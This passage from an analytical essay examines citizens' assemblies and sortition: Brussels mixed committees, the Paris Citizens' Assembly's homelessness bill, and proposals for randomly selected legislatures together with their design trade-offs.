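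Two citizens and two members, again drawn by lottery, write the final report, which also lists the recommendations that members rejected. The report goes to the standing committee whose members took part. The committee has six months to respond to the recommendations, with reasons, at a public meeting to which the citizens are invited. If a recommendation falls under a different committee's responsibility, that committee has nine months. Members then question the minister responsible or table a resolution or a draft law, and the minister has to account for what the government has done about each recommendation.

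Using a standing committee prevents politicians from volunteering for a topic to get the answer they want, which was a problem with the Irish design. It also means that the politicians who must respond to the report have already spent several days discussing it with citizens, which should make it harder for them to dismiss. But they get two chances to oppose a proposal, first when the mixed committee votes and again in their response.

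### Why the citizens' votes are only advisory

Under Article 33 of the Belgian constitution, all powers come from the nation and can be exercised only in the ways the constitution lays down. In a 1985 opinion, which it has since confirmed several times, the Council of State read this to mean that Belgium is a purely representative system, in which citizens make decisions only by voting in elections. *L'institutionnalisation (in)achevée du tirage au sort en Belgique* (Aerts and Grandjean, 2025) explains that, as a result, no Belgian panel chosen by lottery can have more than an advisory role unless the federal parliament changes the constitution.

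Two further rules made mixed committees difficult. Under Article 116, regional parliaments consist of elected members, and a 1980 law requires their committees to reflect the strength of the parties. In 2018 the Council of State relied partly on that law when it gave an unfavourable opinion on an Ecolo proposal for the French-speaking parliament. It also objected that the name "mixed committee" put citizens and members on an equal footing.

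Ecolo solved the problem mostly through wording. The new rules describe a "deliberative committee" of members of parliament that invites citizens to take part in its work. The parliaments put this in their internal rules, which nobody can challenge before the Council of State, and separated the citizens' votes from the members'. The N-VA, a Flemish nationalist party, said a special law would have been better but admitted it would be unconstitutional. The far-left PTB-PVDA wanted to send committee proposals to a referendum, but Ecolo replied that this wasn't feasible.

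Reuchamps argued in *Belgium's experiment in permanent forms of deliberative democracy* (January 2020) that, given these legal limits, the committees' influence would depend on how well citizens and members deliberated together. This leaves out a strength of Brussels's two-vote rule, which lets anyone see whether the politicians overruled the citizens, and which politicians did so. Ireland's secret pooled ballot hid any disagreement between the two groups. Brussels's public vote also lets a party check that its members have followed its line, which the Irish ballot was designed to prevent.

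The French-speaking parliament later considered giving citizens rights equivalent to members'. It reviewed its rules between October 2022 and March 2023, then heard from constitutional lawyers, including at the session recorded in *Commission plénière du mercredi 5 juillet 2023* (2023). More than two years later, Aerts and Grandjean still described the citizens' votes as advisory.

### What the committees have done since 2021

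The first committee met in April 2021 to discuss how Brussels should introduce 5G mobile networks, taking account of health, the environment and the economy. The next two were on homelessness and the role of citizens in a crisis. Later ones covered biodiversity in the city and training that combines study with paid work. The French-speaking parliament counted five committees in the first two years (Parlement francophone bruxellois, 2023).

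The pace then dropped, and in November 2025 Aerts and Grandjean counted only six committees. The rules forbid starting a committee in the nine months before a regional election, so the June 2024 election explains part of the slowdown, but not all of it.

Participants mostly liked working together. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, 95% of members of parliament said citizens had contributed to effective and constructive discussions, and 82% of citizens felt they understood the political system better. The president of the committee on crises told a Parlement francophone bruxellois meeting that nearly everyone on it had called the presence of both groups a great asset. These answers are encouraging, but they don't show whether citizens felt able to contradict a politician or how often they did. The parliaments gather such views through questionnaires, and people who have just spent several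 days on a shared project are likely to rate it favourably.

The committee on crises adopted all 22 of its recommendations unanimously. The citizens and politicians may have persuaded each other. Or they may have dropped or softened anything controversial before the vote, which would be easy in private discussions where everyone knows that only the politicians' votes count. Comparing the citizens' early drafts with the final text would help show which explanation is right.

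Far less is known about what happened to the recommendations. Aerts and Grandjean describe the follow-up to Belgium's committees and panels as weak and sometimes absent. Nobody seems to have published a count for Brussels like the one for Ostbelgien's first 45 recommendations. In 2019 the liberal party MR abstained partly because the new rules didn't oblige anyone to carry out the recommendations. It also complained that politicians hadn't followed the recommendations of a 40-person citizens' panel on transport in 2017.

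The system still formally exists. In autumn 2025 the two parliaments appointed four outside experts to the support committee for two years, from 25 eligible candidates, according to the French-speaking parliament's *Séance plénière du vendredi 7 novembre 2025* (2025). One is Julian Clarenne, whose legal analysis of Ostbelgien raised similar constitutional doubts. It's unclear whether any committee has met in 2026.

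### Wallonia's single attempt

The Walloon parliament copied the Brussels model in 2020 and held its first mixed committee in 2023–24. Thirty citizens and ten members of parliament spent five Sundays discussing how to involve residents permanently in political decisions. The question came from a citizens' group that wanted Wallonia to adopt Ostbelgien's system. When the committee finished in February 2024, Democracy Technologies wrote that it seemed to have paid off, though some had thought it a gamble.

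Four months later an election changed the governing majority, and nothing came of the recommendations. Even if the ten members were willing to defend their work, members of parliament who have lost power can do little for a proposal. In 2023 and 2024, the federal parliament's two chambers passed laws allowing mixed committees, but by November 2025 they had not held one.

### Did politicians' presence raise uptake?

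Ireland offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because its next assembly had no politicians. Farrell and colleagues think the parties left them out because abortion was so politically risky. Voters approved one famous proposal from each body in a referendum, which suggests that politicians don't need to sit in an assembly to support its proposals. On abortion, a parliamentary committee later studied the citizens' report and wrote its own version, which gave politicians a stake in the proposal.

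But the comparison proves little either way, because same-sex marriage and abortion were different questions under different governments, and public opinion was already moving towards both changes. Canada's assemblies are also a poor comparison, because they proposed changing the system that had elected the politicians. Irish politicians were reluctant to change their own electoral system even inside the Convention.

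The Convention's less famous recommendations are a better test, and their record is mixed. Farrell and colleagues write that the government accepted many of the Convention's proposals, but politicalreform.ie's 2016 count was much less favourable. Convention members chose two of the topics themselves. The government rejected the proposals on economic, social and cultural rights, while the Dáil carried out most of those on parliamentary reform, which gave its own members more influence. On these two topics, politicians seem to have adopted what suited them rather than defended proposals they had helped to make.

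Any future comparison also has to account for proposals that a mixed body drops before it reports. In Brussels, the members of parliament on a committee can vote down a recommendation that an all-citizen panel would have sent to parliament. Suppose 45 citizens support 20 recommendations, the members of parliament reject eight, and parliament later carries out nine of the remaining 12. Uptake would be 75% of what the committee adopted but 45% of what the citizens supported. If a citizens-only panel sent all 20 and parliament carried out the same nine, its uptake would be 45%, so the mixed committee would look much more successful even though the same recommendations were carried out. Negotiation inside the committee could widen the gap, because citizens may give up an idea before anyone votes on it.

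Belgium would be a good place to do this properly. Ostbelgien and Brussels work under the same constitution, and politicians in both must give reasons when they respond to recommendations, but only Brussels has politicians present while citizens write them. Brussels also records the citizens' votes separately, so researchers could start with the recommendations citizens supported and track what happened to each.

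## Paris, 2021–2026: a standing assembly that writes bills

The Paris Citizens' Assembly is a permanent body of 100 residents chosen by lottery, with a new group taking over roughly every year. Once a year it can put a bill to the city council for a vote. Members write the bill with politicians and city officials, but they approve the final text without politicians voting, whereas on a Brussels mixed committee politicians vote alongside the citizens.

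In 2019, a panel of 30 residents chosen by lottery proposed a permanent assembly. The council agreed and set it up on 14 October 2021. The city asked the non-profit FIDE for a design. FIDE's note *The "Assemblée Citoyenne de Paris" as an institutionalized model of deliberative democracy* describes the assembly as an extended version of Ostbelgien's system.

Since the second cohort, 80 members have come from the electoral rolls, 15 have been residents from outside the European Union and five have been aged 16 or 17, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*. The final draw also balances the group by gender, age, education and district.

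### What the council must do with a citizen bill

The "bill" is a *délibération*, a formal decision of the city council. It can commit the city's staff and money but can't change national law. Article 15 of the council's rules of procedure lets the assembly put a citizen bill to the council's vote once a year, through the deputy mayor responsible for citizen participation. Ville de Paris' *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (2025), the assembly's second bill, quotes the key sentence of the article.

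The procedure is binding, but the council can still vote no. The sentence sets no deadline, doesn't require the council to explain a rejection and doesn't specify what happens if the deputy mayor refuses to pass a bill on. The 2025 bill is headed as a bill of the executive, presented in the assembly's name. That probably helps it pass, because the mayor's majority votes on the mayor's own bill. It also gives the mayor a good reason to care what the assembly writes.

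The assembly can also send the council a *vœu* ("wish"), a request with no legal force. The city promised to reply in writing to everything the assembly produces, on receipt and again a year later.

FIDE's design let the assembly choose the subject of its bill, but in practice members have chosen from a list. The executive offered the second cohort policing, homelessness or advertising in public spaces, and the city gave the third cohort four options. Members have been freer to choose the subjects of their wishes.

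The first cohort worked from November 2021 to March 2023. Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025), a follow-up report on that cohort, lists three wishes and no bill. (Mehr Demokratie credits the cohort with four wishes and a bill, which doesn't match the city's totals.) Only 31 of the 100 members attended the last plenary, where they voted on the wishes, according to Ville de Paris' *Compte-rendu Séance plénière du 11 mars 2023* (2023). Even if the lottery matched the population well, a vote by the third who attended is much weaker evidence of what Parisians would want than a vote by all 100 members.

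### From 43 recommendations to 20 measures

The second cohort chose homelessness as its topic. Most of what outsiders know about how it wrote the bill comes from people involved in the assembly. DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* is an interview with Elian Belon, the civil servant who serves as the assembly's secretary general. DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies, and its founder, Claudia Chwalisz, helped design this one. She also wrote the other main account, *From Recommendations to Implementation*, in which she praises the result as genuine "co-creation".

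About 40 members joined the homelessness group, knowing it would take more of their time than the other group, which worked on greening the city. They attended 16 half-day workshops, made seven site visits and heard more than 30 witnesses, and were paid €50 per half day. They learned that emergency accommodation is the state's responsibility, not the city's, so they addressed some of their proposals to the state. Neither account describes any other legal check. By the end they had 43 recommendations.

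Members then met politicians and officials three times to turn the recommendations into a bill. They went through them one by one, asking what was possible and how soon. They also looked at what the city was already doing, merged some proposals and dropped others. Some of the discussions were tense and ran over time. Belon says they settled the text "down to the comma".

The working group approved the remaining 20 measures and took them to the full assembly, which could still amend them. Belon says the assembly's final vote was unanimous, but doesn't say how many of the 100 members took part. The organisers had invited opposition parties to every plenary and talked to all the parties before the bill reached the council. After the bill went through the council's committees, two assembly members presented it, and the council passed it on 10 July 2024. Neither Belon nor Chwalisz gives the council's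 vote count or mentions any amendment by the council, though Chwalisz says some parties remained sceptical.

### Three measures, from proposal to follow-up

Neither account lists the original 43 recommendations, so the first column uses the closest substitute, Belon's description of what members wanted. The other two columns come from Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025), the follow-up report on the second cohort.

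| | Members' aim, according to Belon | Text the council adopted | City's report, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people leaving care | Support until 25 instead of 18 | Offer all of them continued contact, and support with their plans until 25 | More follow-up after 21, with the aim of doubling the number reached by the end of 2025 |
| Emergency accommodation | 3,000 more places, mainly a demand on the state | Plan at least 3,000 new places | Several new sites, including two for about 130 people in total |
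| New arrivals in France | A reception centre like one that had closed | Open a place to receive people as they arrive | Two more day centres |

The measure on young people leaving care seems to have become weaker at each stage. Belon describes it as extending social aid, which sounds like a right to continued help. The adopted text includes contact and support but does not specify how much. A year later, the city described keeping in touch after 21 as its first step. But Belon was summarising from memory, so the difference between the first two versions may only be loose wording.

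"Plan" is also a more cautious verb than "increase", although it's a reasonable one for places that the state is supposed to provide.

### What the city carried out

The city published its report on time, a year after the vote. It covers all 20 measures but includes very little about what they cost.

Some of the clearest results were changes in how services work together. Since September 2024, every district has had a committee where social services and charities discuss individual homeless people. The committees met 65 times in 2024 and drew up plans for more than 200 people. The city created 15 posts to support this kind of work. It also opened nine advice points on legal rights in 2025, bringing the total to 46, and introduced a grant of up to €500 for people living on the street. However, the grant comes from a fund for young people, and the measure had asked the city only to study a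 new form of aid for vulnerable people.

Other measures shrank. The bill called for a study following young people in care from age 17 to 25, but the city's observatory planned a "flash" study using case files and interviews a few months after they left care, with results due in autumn 2025. A "massive" campaign to persuade landlords to let homes through a city scheme had so far produced an action plan and a survey of 422 landlords. The report gives no running total for the 3,000 places.

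Not everything in the report can be credited to the bill, and Gdańsk's figures had the same problem. One of the reforms listed, which lets homeless people go to any of three reception centres, began in April 2024, three months before the council passed the bill. The city funded 2,657 social homes in 2024 under an existing policy.

The city has followed up on wishes more slowly and less consistently. The second cohort's wish called for 100 "garden streets" by the end of the council's term, with permeable open soil on at least half of each. The city reported that it had greened more than 300 streets and squares since 2020, but it identified only seven as garden streets, and it treats the 50% figure as a goal rather than a requirement. Work on speech therapy in schools, part of one of the first cohort's wishes, was still on hold in July 2025 because the city hadn't found a therapist. The same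 wish suggested using TikTok's book reviewers to get children reading, but the city now tells its reading staff that TikTok isn't much use.

### Does joint drafting strengthen a proposal or filter it?

Chwalisz argues that recommendations often get diluted or forgotten because citizens hand them over and leave. If officials raise practical objections while the citizens are still writing, the citizens can answer them or find another way to get what they want. Ostbelgien's first assemblies lacked this help, and their recommendations suffered as a result. The Paris members also kept some power, because the bill needed the assembly's approval before it went to the council.

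But officials know the budget and the law far better than the members do, and they will have to do the work. When everyone in the room is asking what's possible, the officials' answer will usually decide the matter. A cautious official can weaken a proposal without refusing it, just by suggesting a softer verb.

The final text looks cautious. Nine of the 20 measures would continue, strengthen or expand things the city was already doing. Only the one on accommodation sets a numerical target for the city, and none sets a date. The garden-streets wish set both, although it has no legal force. It is odd that the stronger instrument is less specific, even if the comparison is a bit unfair because the city controls its streets but shares responsibility for homelessness with the state.

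The larger problem is that the public can't see what the officials filtered out, whereas in Ostbelgien and Brussels politicians' refusals are on the public record. The council passed all 20 of the Paris measures, but the published accounts don't show whether members got from 43 to 20 by merging nearly everything or by giving up their best ideas. The city could easily publish a table showing what happened to each of the 43, with a reason for each one dropped.

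Joint drafting probably makes a proposal easier to pass and carry out, partly by making it less demanding, though the evidence for this comes mostly from one bill. The 20 measures reached a vote intact, unlike many of the French climate convention's proposals.

### Was this the first law written by citizens?

Chwalisz calls the homelessness bill the first time that "a major political body directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly into law". That description fits only loosely, because the members wrote the bill with officials and politicians, and a city council's decision is not legislation in the usual sense. DemocracyNext also calls Paris a city of 11 million, which is roughly the population of the whole urban region. The council governs only the city itself, which has about 1.35 million registered voters.

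Michigan's redistricting commission is an earlier case that sits awkwardly with Chwalisz's claim. Its 2021 maps needed nobody else's approval, so it had more power than the Paris assembly has. But it was a small commission with one technical task, and no political body passed its maps, so the case doesn't strictly contradict the claim. In Ireland, panels' proposals led to changes in the constitution, but ministers drafted the amendments.

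Mehr Demokratie reports the city's narrower claim that this was the first municipal decision in France to come directly from a citizens' assembly. The claim is plausible, and none of the earlier cases contradicts it.

### The third cohort and the 2026 election

The third cohort started in September 2024 and chose local democracy from its four options. Only 48 members took part in the workshops. They held 44 hearings, 16 of them with city staff, and wrote another bill with 20 measures. The council passed it in July 2025.

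The bill would give Parisians modest powers, although its title promises "new powers to decide". Residents could suggest questions for city-wide votes, for example, but the executive would make the final choice and have to explain it publicly. The members say they deliberately prioritised improving existing schemes over inventing new ones. They also attached 16 proposals for the state, which the council didn't vote on. The bill left its funding to later decisions, including the 2027 budget, which a newly elected council would set.

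One measure only invited Paris's districts to create their own assemblies, because the members knew the city couldn't force them to. Ville de Paris' *Création d'Assemblées citoyennes d'arrondissement* (draft, October 2025) sets minimum rules for districts that want one. Each assembly would need at least 22 members, at least 70% of them chosen by lottery. It could submit wishes and bills to its district council, which would have to report back regularly on what it had done with them.

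Parisians elected a new city council in March 2026. It chose Emmanuel Grégoire as mayor by 103 votes out of 163, according to Ville de Paris' *Emmanuel Grégoire officially elected mayor of Paris* (2026). In July the council adopted new rules of procedure. The assembly's right to submit a bill had been in the old rules, so the council could remove that right by a simple vote. The Conseil de Paris' *Compte rendu sommaire* (2026), the summary record of that session, doesn't show whether the right survived. It's also unclear whether a fourth cohort has started work.

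Two votes in the same record give some idea of how the new council treats proposals like the assembly's. The council voted 105 to 8 against one party group's proposal to fund a 500-place centre for new arrivals, which resembled an idea in the homelessness bill. It also voted 82 to 32 against that group's request to carry out the recommendations a separate citizens' convention had made on protecting children and organising their time. It adopted the executive's own version instead.

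## Plans for legislatures chosen by lot, 1985–2026

The Paris assembly can write a bill, but an elected council decides whether to pass it. Some reformers want to seat randomly chosen citizens in the legislature itself, with a legal share of the power to make laws. No national parliament has tried this, so the arguments draw on theory, on ancient Athens and on the weaker bodies that governments have set up.

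### Three early plans

In *A Citizen Legislature* (1985), Ernest Callenbach and Michael Phillips proposed filling the US House of Representatives by lottery. Voters would still elect the Senate. Each chamber could reject the other's bills, and the president could veto bills the House passed.

The political theorist Robert Dahl was more cautious in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). His "minipopulus" was a group of about a thousand randomly chosen people who would study one issue for perhaps a year, with specialists to advise them, and then announce their conclusions. Elected politicians could block those conclusions by not acting on them, and Bouricius (2013), in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, lists the minipopulus among the advisory schemes.

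*The Athenian Option* (1998), by Anthony Barnett and Peter Carty, proposed replacing the hereditary peers in Britain's House of Lords, who were then a majority of its members, with citizens chosen by lot. The new members would examine bills and could ask the elected House of Commons to reconsider them, but the Commons would still make the final decision.

Escobar and Elstub outline reforms for UK parliaments, including a "House of Citizens" that would examine government bills and suggest changes. It might also have the right to force a debate or a formal reply from ministers.

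### What Athens did

Advocates of these plans usually cite Athens. In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, a Council of 500 citizens, drawn by lot each year, prepared business for the People's Assembly. The Assembly was an open meeting with room for 6,000 to 8,000 of the 30,000 to 60,000 eligible men. Courts of 501 to 1,501 citizens could overrule it. From about 402 BC the Assembly could no longer pass laws itself. It could only call for a panel of 1,001 citizens over 30, also chosen by lot, to vote on a proposed law. The Athenians elected a few specialists, such as generals. They excluded women and slaves from all these bodies.

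The Athenians also added safeguards to their lotteries, which Owen and Smith (2018) describe in detail in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*. Each year they drew a pool of 6,000 citizens for the courts and legislative panels. Further lotteries assigned jurors to courtrooms, and each court sat for a single day, so a rich man with a lawsuit could hardly know whom to bribe. Jurors heard both sides and voted without discussing the case. On the Council, 50 members at a time ran daily business for a tenth of the year, with a new chairman drawn every day, and nobody could serve more than twice.

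*Selection by Lot and Democracy*, a study of the Athenian system, says in its abstract that modern advocates overlook how complex that system was. The criticism is fair, because most modern plans copy the lottery but leave out many of the safeguards.

### A chamber chosen by lot beside an elected one

A bill might, for example, tax carbon dioxide at €50 a tonne in a country where this would raise €10 billion a year. If it gave €6 billion to households as rebates and another €6 billion to public transport, it would cost €2 billion more than it raised, and that money would have to come from elsewhere.

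Gastil and Wright (2018), in *Legislature by Lot*, propose a legislature with one elected chamber and one chosen by lot. The chambers would have equal powers, so either could introduce a bill, and each would vote on bills the other had passed. newDemocracy's *Why not select politicians as randomly as jurists?* presents this as a way to force elected politicians to vote on subjects they would rather avoid, using climate policy as its example.

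In Gastil and Wright's draft of the article, citizens serve either two years, with the option of a second term, or five years, with about a fifth of the chamber replaced annually. Their pay could match that of elected members. In Britain, a salary of twice the median income would mean a pay cut for only the top 13% of earners. After an introductory course, the chamber offers new members three months' salary to leave, which should screen out people who only want the money. Those who stay receive compulsory training and professional staff. They cast their final votes in secret, and only a large supermajority of their colleagues can expel them.

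This chamber is well placed to deal with the €2 billion gap because its members also vote on hospitals and schools and can decide what to cut. Gastil and Wright reject short-lived panels because they think only a permanent assembly has time to weigh one policy against another.

Expertise is a bigger problem. Members have to form views on subjects from carbon prices to criminal law, and most arrive with no experience of any of them. Gastil and Wright expect rival campaign groups to organise the technical evidence around their own positions, which would help members see past the experts' preferences. Escobar and Elstub worry that such a broad workload would lead members to rely on lobbyists or take their cues from parties in the elected chamber.

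Gastil and Wright expect little bargaining among the citizens. Farmers, hauliers and unions, for example, will all want exemptions from a carbon tax, but nobody has authorised a randomly chosen farmer to make a deal for other farmers. Parties can make such deals, which is one reason Gastil and Wright keep an elected chamber. They also think that parties help poorer people organise and that elections train political leaders.

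They suggest starting with Canada's Senate (105 seats), a lower house such as New Hampshire's (400 seats), or a new chamber for the European Union (250 seats). In an ideal random draw, the margins of error would be about 10, 5 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

### When the two chambers disagree

If the chamber chosen by lot passes a carbon tax and the elected chamber passes a version that exempts farmers and hauliers, Gastil and Wright's draft calls for a "reconciliation process" but leaves its design open. If the talks fail, so does the bill, which means opponents of a new law need to win in only one chamber.

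Vandamme, Jacquet and colleagues (2018), in *Intercameral Relations in a Bicameral Elected and Sortition Legislature*, expect such disputes to be especially bitter if each chamber has a veto, because elected members could claim legitimacy from having been voted in and the citizens chosen by lot could claim it from resembling the people. Abizadeh (2020), in *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition*, sees the same difference as a reason to have both chambers. In his view, elections let people act politically and hold their representatives to account but conflict with political equality, so he would fill Canada's Senate by lot as a compromise. This is a good argument for having two chambers, but it doesn't settle which should prevail when they disagree.

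In *A Randomly Selected Chamber*, Vandamme and Verret-Hamelin propose a second chamber of citizens chosen by lot, with no veto, that would leave the elected chamber's powers untouched. This would avoid deadlock, but the citizens would have to persuade politicians who were free to ignore them.

Owen and Smith list several rules in between. The table applies them to a carbon tax that the elected chamber has passed and sent to an assembly of 300 citizens.

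| Rule | 165 vote for it (55%) | 114 vote for it (38%) |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can only delay | Passes | Goes back, but the elected chamber can insist |
| Simple majority needed | Passes | Fails |
| 60% to pass, under 40% to fail | Goes back to the elected chamber | Fails |
| 75% to pass, under 25% to fail | Binding referendum | Binding referendum |

Under the 60/40 rule, a clear result is unlikely to be due to chance in who was drawn, since the margin of error for 300 people is about 6 points. But the rule doesn't always end a dispute, because a bill that comes back and gets 55% again is still undecided.

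The 75/25 rule, borrowed from the students' union at Leeds University, always produces a decision. Its weakness is that most controversial bills would get between 25 and 75 percent support and go to a referendum. Voters in British Columbia struggled to learn about a single referendum, and a parliament that passed 30 controversial bills a year could face dozens.

### One legislature for each subject

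Alexander Guerrero's *Against Elections* (2014) proposes splitting the legislature into single-issue bodies, each with 300 citizens chosen by lot for three-year terms. Twenty such bodies would seat 6,000 people. A hundred new members would replace a hundred old ones each year, so most members would always have at least a year's experience. They would hear from experts, consult the public and choose their own agenda within their subject.

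This design is good for building expertise. By their third year, members of a climate legislature would understand carbon prices much better than most elected politicians do, and they could ignore farming and defence while they learned. Owen and Smith object that Guerrero, like Gastil and Wright, proposes fairly small bodies without rapid rotation, so lobbyists would have reason to target the same few hundred people for years.

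The carbon tax also shows how hard it is to divide politics into subjects. The climate legislature would want to set the price, but the bill also concerns tax, energy and transport. If the tax legislature refuses to approve the €2 billion, or the transport legislature prefers roads to buses, there has to be a rule for settling the dispute. The legislatures could meet jointly, but this gets unwieldy with three or four of them. A separate budget body could set limits for all of them, but it would become the most powerful body in the system, and its members would need to understand every subject.

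Bargaining is difficult for a similar reason. A government that wants farmers to accept a fuel tax might offer them higher payments for planting trees, but a climate legislature can't do that if another body controls farm payments. This division of powers prevents useful deals, though supporters might reply that it also prevents the worst kind of vote-trading, in which a member backs a colleague's wasteful road in return for support on schools.

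### Separate bodies to propose, draft and decide

Bouricius argues that any single body chosen by lot faces conflicts it can't resolve. For example, long terms build expertise but make members worth corrupting, and letting anyone speak brings in useful knowledge but also special interests. His plan, modelled loosely on Athens, therefore divides lawmaking into tasks and gives each to a body suited to it.

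| Body | Who sits on it | What it does with the carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda Council | Citizens drawn from volunteers | Decides that the country needs a law on emissions |
| Interest Panels | About 12 volunteers each, with no limit on the number of panels | Write rival drafts, perhaps one by hauliers and one by environmentalists |
| Review Panel | About 150 citizens drawn from volunteers, full-time for about three years | Holds hearings and combines the drafts into one bill |
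| Policy Jury | At least 400 citizens, with service close to compulsory, for perhaps a week | Hears the case for and against, then votes in secret |

newDemocracy's *Multi-Body Sortition*, a summary of the plan, gives Agenda Council members three-year terms. If the council ignored emissions, a petition with enough signatures could put them on the agenda. Two more bodies chosen by lot protect the process. A Rules Council sets the procedures, including the threshold for petitions, and an Oversight Council supervises the staff and hears complaints about biased presentations.

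Members of the Policy Jury don't discuss the bill with one another. Bouricius borrows this rule from the Athenian panels, because discussion can push a group towards an extreme position or towards the views of its most confident members. Voting separately also keeps the 400 jurors close to a proper sample, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Near-compulsory service would reduce self-selection.

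But the jurors all hear the same presentation. If it leaves out the effect on rural drivers, it can mislead all 400 of them. A lot therefore depends on the Oversight Council, whose members would need to know enough to notice what an expert had left out.

The plan makes good use of expertise and leaves some room for bargaining, because hauliers on an Interest Panel know that a draft that favours them too much will probably fail before a jury. But the Review Panel has more influence than its lack of a final vote suggests, because its members serve for years and decide what the jury sees. A lobbyist could persuade them to weaken a bill, or never to finish it, without having to persuade any jurors.

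### The budget problem

Bouricius sees an advantage in having each jury vote on one bill, since nobody can bundle unrelated measures or trade votes. For a budget, however, separate votes can be a serious flaw. Suppose the carbon bill is split into three, and without a new tax the country could afford either the rebates or the public transport, but not both. Suppose also that citizens divide into three equal groups.

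| Group | Rebates | Public transport | Carbon tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants both, and will pay for them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wants only the rebates | Yes | No | No |
| Wants only the transport | No | Yes | No |
| **Result** | **Passes, 2 to 1** | **Passes, 2 to 1** | **Fails, 1 to 2** |

Everyone in the table has an affordable plan, but their combined votes approve €12 billion of spending and no tax to pay for it. Even perfectly representative juries would do this, and so could Guerrero's separate legislatures or an ordinary parliament that voted item by item. A parliament can at least see the total and renegotiate, but Bouricius's juries will already have disbanded.

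The designs could avoid the problem by requiring every spending bill to include its own funding, or by giving one jury the whole budget. The second remedy has some precedent in Canada Bay, a Sydney suburb, where Bouricius says a panel chosen by lot drafted the budget. A national budget is much larger, however, and a jury that could only accept or reject it might have to choose between a bad budget and none.

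### Long service and the risk of capture

Owen and Smith's main objection to Gastil and Wright's chamber is that its members would serve too long and have too much to decide. Under the plan, continuing members can keep the committee seats they like best. Over time, a few experienced people would control the important committees, and lobbyists would learn who they were. Elected politicians are lobbied too, but a party watches how its members vote and limits what any one of them can offer, a protection that citizens chosen by lot lack. Politicians in the elected chamber would also be experienced at undermining a rival.

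The plan would replace the chamber with a pool of 6,000 citizens, renewed every year or two. When a bill arrived, one lottery would pick people from the pool, and another would assign them to assemblies of 150 to 300, each dealing with a single issue. An assembly would need at most about 25 days, and its members would then sit out the next session. An independent office would choose facilitators, also by lot. Nobody could spend years cultivating the members who would decide on a carbon tax, for example, because their names wouldn't be known in advance.

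The drawback is that these assemblies can only react. Owen and Smith think a body chosen by lot shouldn't both set its own agenda and scrutinise bills, because members whose favourite issue wasn't chosen would form factions or lose interest. They also say they know of no lottery body that has set agendas effectively. This claim is too strong, since Bouricius describes the Athenian Council doing much of that work. Ostbelgien's council has also chosen topics since 2019, although only for advisory assemblies. Neither council also scrutinised the resulting laws, so these examples don't undermine Owen and Smith's main argument for separating the two tasks.

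Owen and Smith are right that Gastil and Wright's chamber has no close precedent. Michigan's redistricting commission has since given people chosen by lot long terms and final authority, but only for the narrow task of drawing electoral districts. The commission got into trouble by trusting a few advisers, which is closer to the capture by experts that Owen and Smith fear than to bribery.

Both pairs of authors worry about corruption, but they disagree about secret votes. Gastil and Wright favour them because a briber can't check how a member voted. Owen and Smith reply that secrecy makes members less answerable to the public and to one another. How long members serve probably matters, because secrecy does little harm when a juror votes once and goes home but would hide a great deal over five years of votes on every subject.

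Bouricius (2018), in *Why Hybrid Bicameralism Is Not Right for Sortition*, agrees with Owen and Smith that an all-purpose chamber doesn't suit people chosen by lot, but goes further and calls the benefits of keeping elections "illusory". The carbon tax example suggests these benefits are real, because his plan has no obvious substitute for parties that can bargain over a whole budget.

Members who serve shorter terms can still be influenced. Bagg (2022) argues that citizens can't judge complex laws without a thorough education, and that this education would give facilitators and well-placed elites many chances to manipulate them. Choosing facilitators by lot, or having an Oversight Council, would make manipulation harder. But such members know less when they arrive, so they depend more on whoever briefs them. Bagg would rather use randomly chosen citizens to guard against corruption, where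 their independence is most useful, than to write policy.

### By what right would they decide?

Even an honest and well-informed chamber would have to justify its authority over everyone else. In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), the philosopher Cristina Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati argue that giving such bodies final authority would take power away from citizens. Voters have an equal say at every election and can remove a government they dislike. An equal chance in a lottery gives them much less power, because after the draw a few hundred people hold all of it and nobody else can vote them out. Lafont has described this as demanding "blind deference" from the public.

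Supporters often reply that people would take turns. About a third of Athenian citizens are thought to have served on the Council at some point. The table shows a person's approximate chance of serving over 60 years in a country of 50 million adults.

| Design | New members a year | Chance of serving |
|---|---|---|
| 400-seat chamber with five-year terms | 80 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Owen and Smith's pool, renewed yearly | 6,000 | 1 in 140 |
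| Policy Juries of 400, for 200 laws a year | 80,000 | 1 in 11 |

Only the juries come anywhere near the Athenian figure, and most jurors would vote on a single law in their lives.

Bouricius also compares his jurors to those in a criminal trial, whom nobody expects to answer to voters. The comparison is limited because a Policy Jury makes a law for everyone, whereas a trial jury applies someone else's law to one defendant, and a higher court can often correct its mistakes.

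Escobar and Elstub suggest a different kind of accountability, in which citizens have to justify their decisions to one another and to the public. This could work for a chamber that debates and publishes its reasons, but not for a Policy Jury, whose members vote in secret without discussion or giving reasons.

Vandamme and Verret-Hamelin suggest that a permanent chamber inside the political system might have the legitimacy that one-off panels lack. A legal mandate would answer the complaint that nobody authorised the members, especially if voters had approved it in a referendum, as in Michigan. But it would not give people outside the chamber any more say over a particular law.

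A right of appeal to a referendum answers Lafont and Urbinati more directly. Under Owen and Smith's 75/25 rule, voters would decide whenever the assembly was divided. However, 80% of an assembly that had studied the carbon tax might support it while most of the public still opposed it, and the rule would then give voters no vote. A petition would let them challenge that decision. In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures can force a referendum on a new federal law, and a similar rule could apply to laws passed by a lottery chamber.

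Such a referendum would leave the decision to people who had not heard the evidence, which advocates of sortition want to avoid. Sending every voter a statement of the assembly's reasons, as Oregon did, would help somewhat. If the public still voted no, it's hard to see why 300 better-informed people should overrule them.

### Landemore and the case for replacing politicians

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has defended a larger role for such bodies than most of her colleagues have. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she put a large assembly chosen by lot at the centre of government, and argued that elections are neither necessary for democracy nor especially democratic. She also proposed ways for everyone else to take part, such as online consultations, citizens' initiatives and referendums. This partly meets the charge of blind deference, but how well depends on how easily people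 outside the assembly can overrule it.

She later joined the committee that oversaw France's convention on the end of life. In her 2026 book, *Politics Without Politicians*, she argues for "citizen rule", in which ordinary people would take over work that elected politicians do now.

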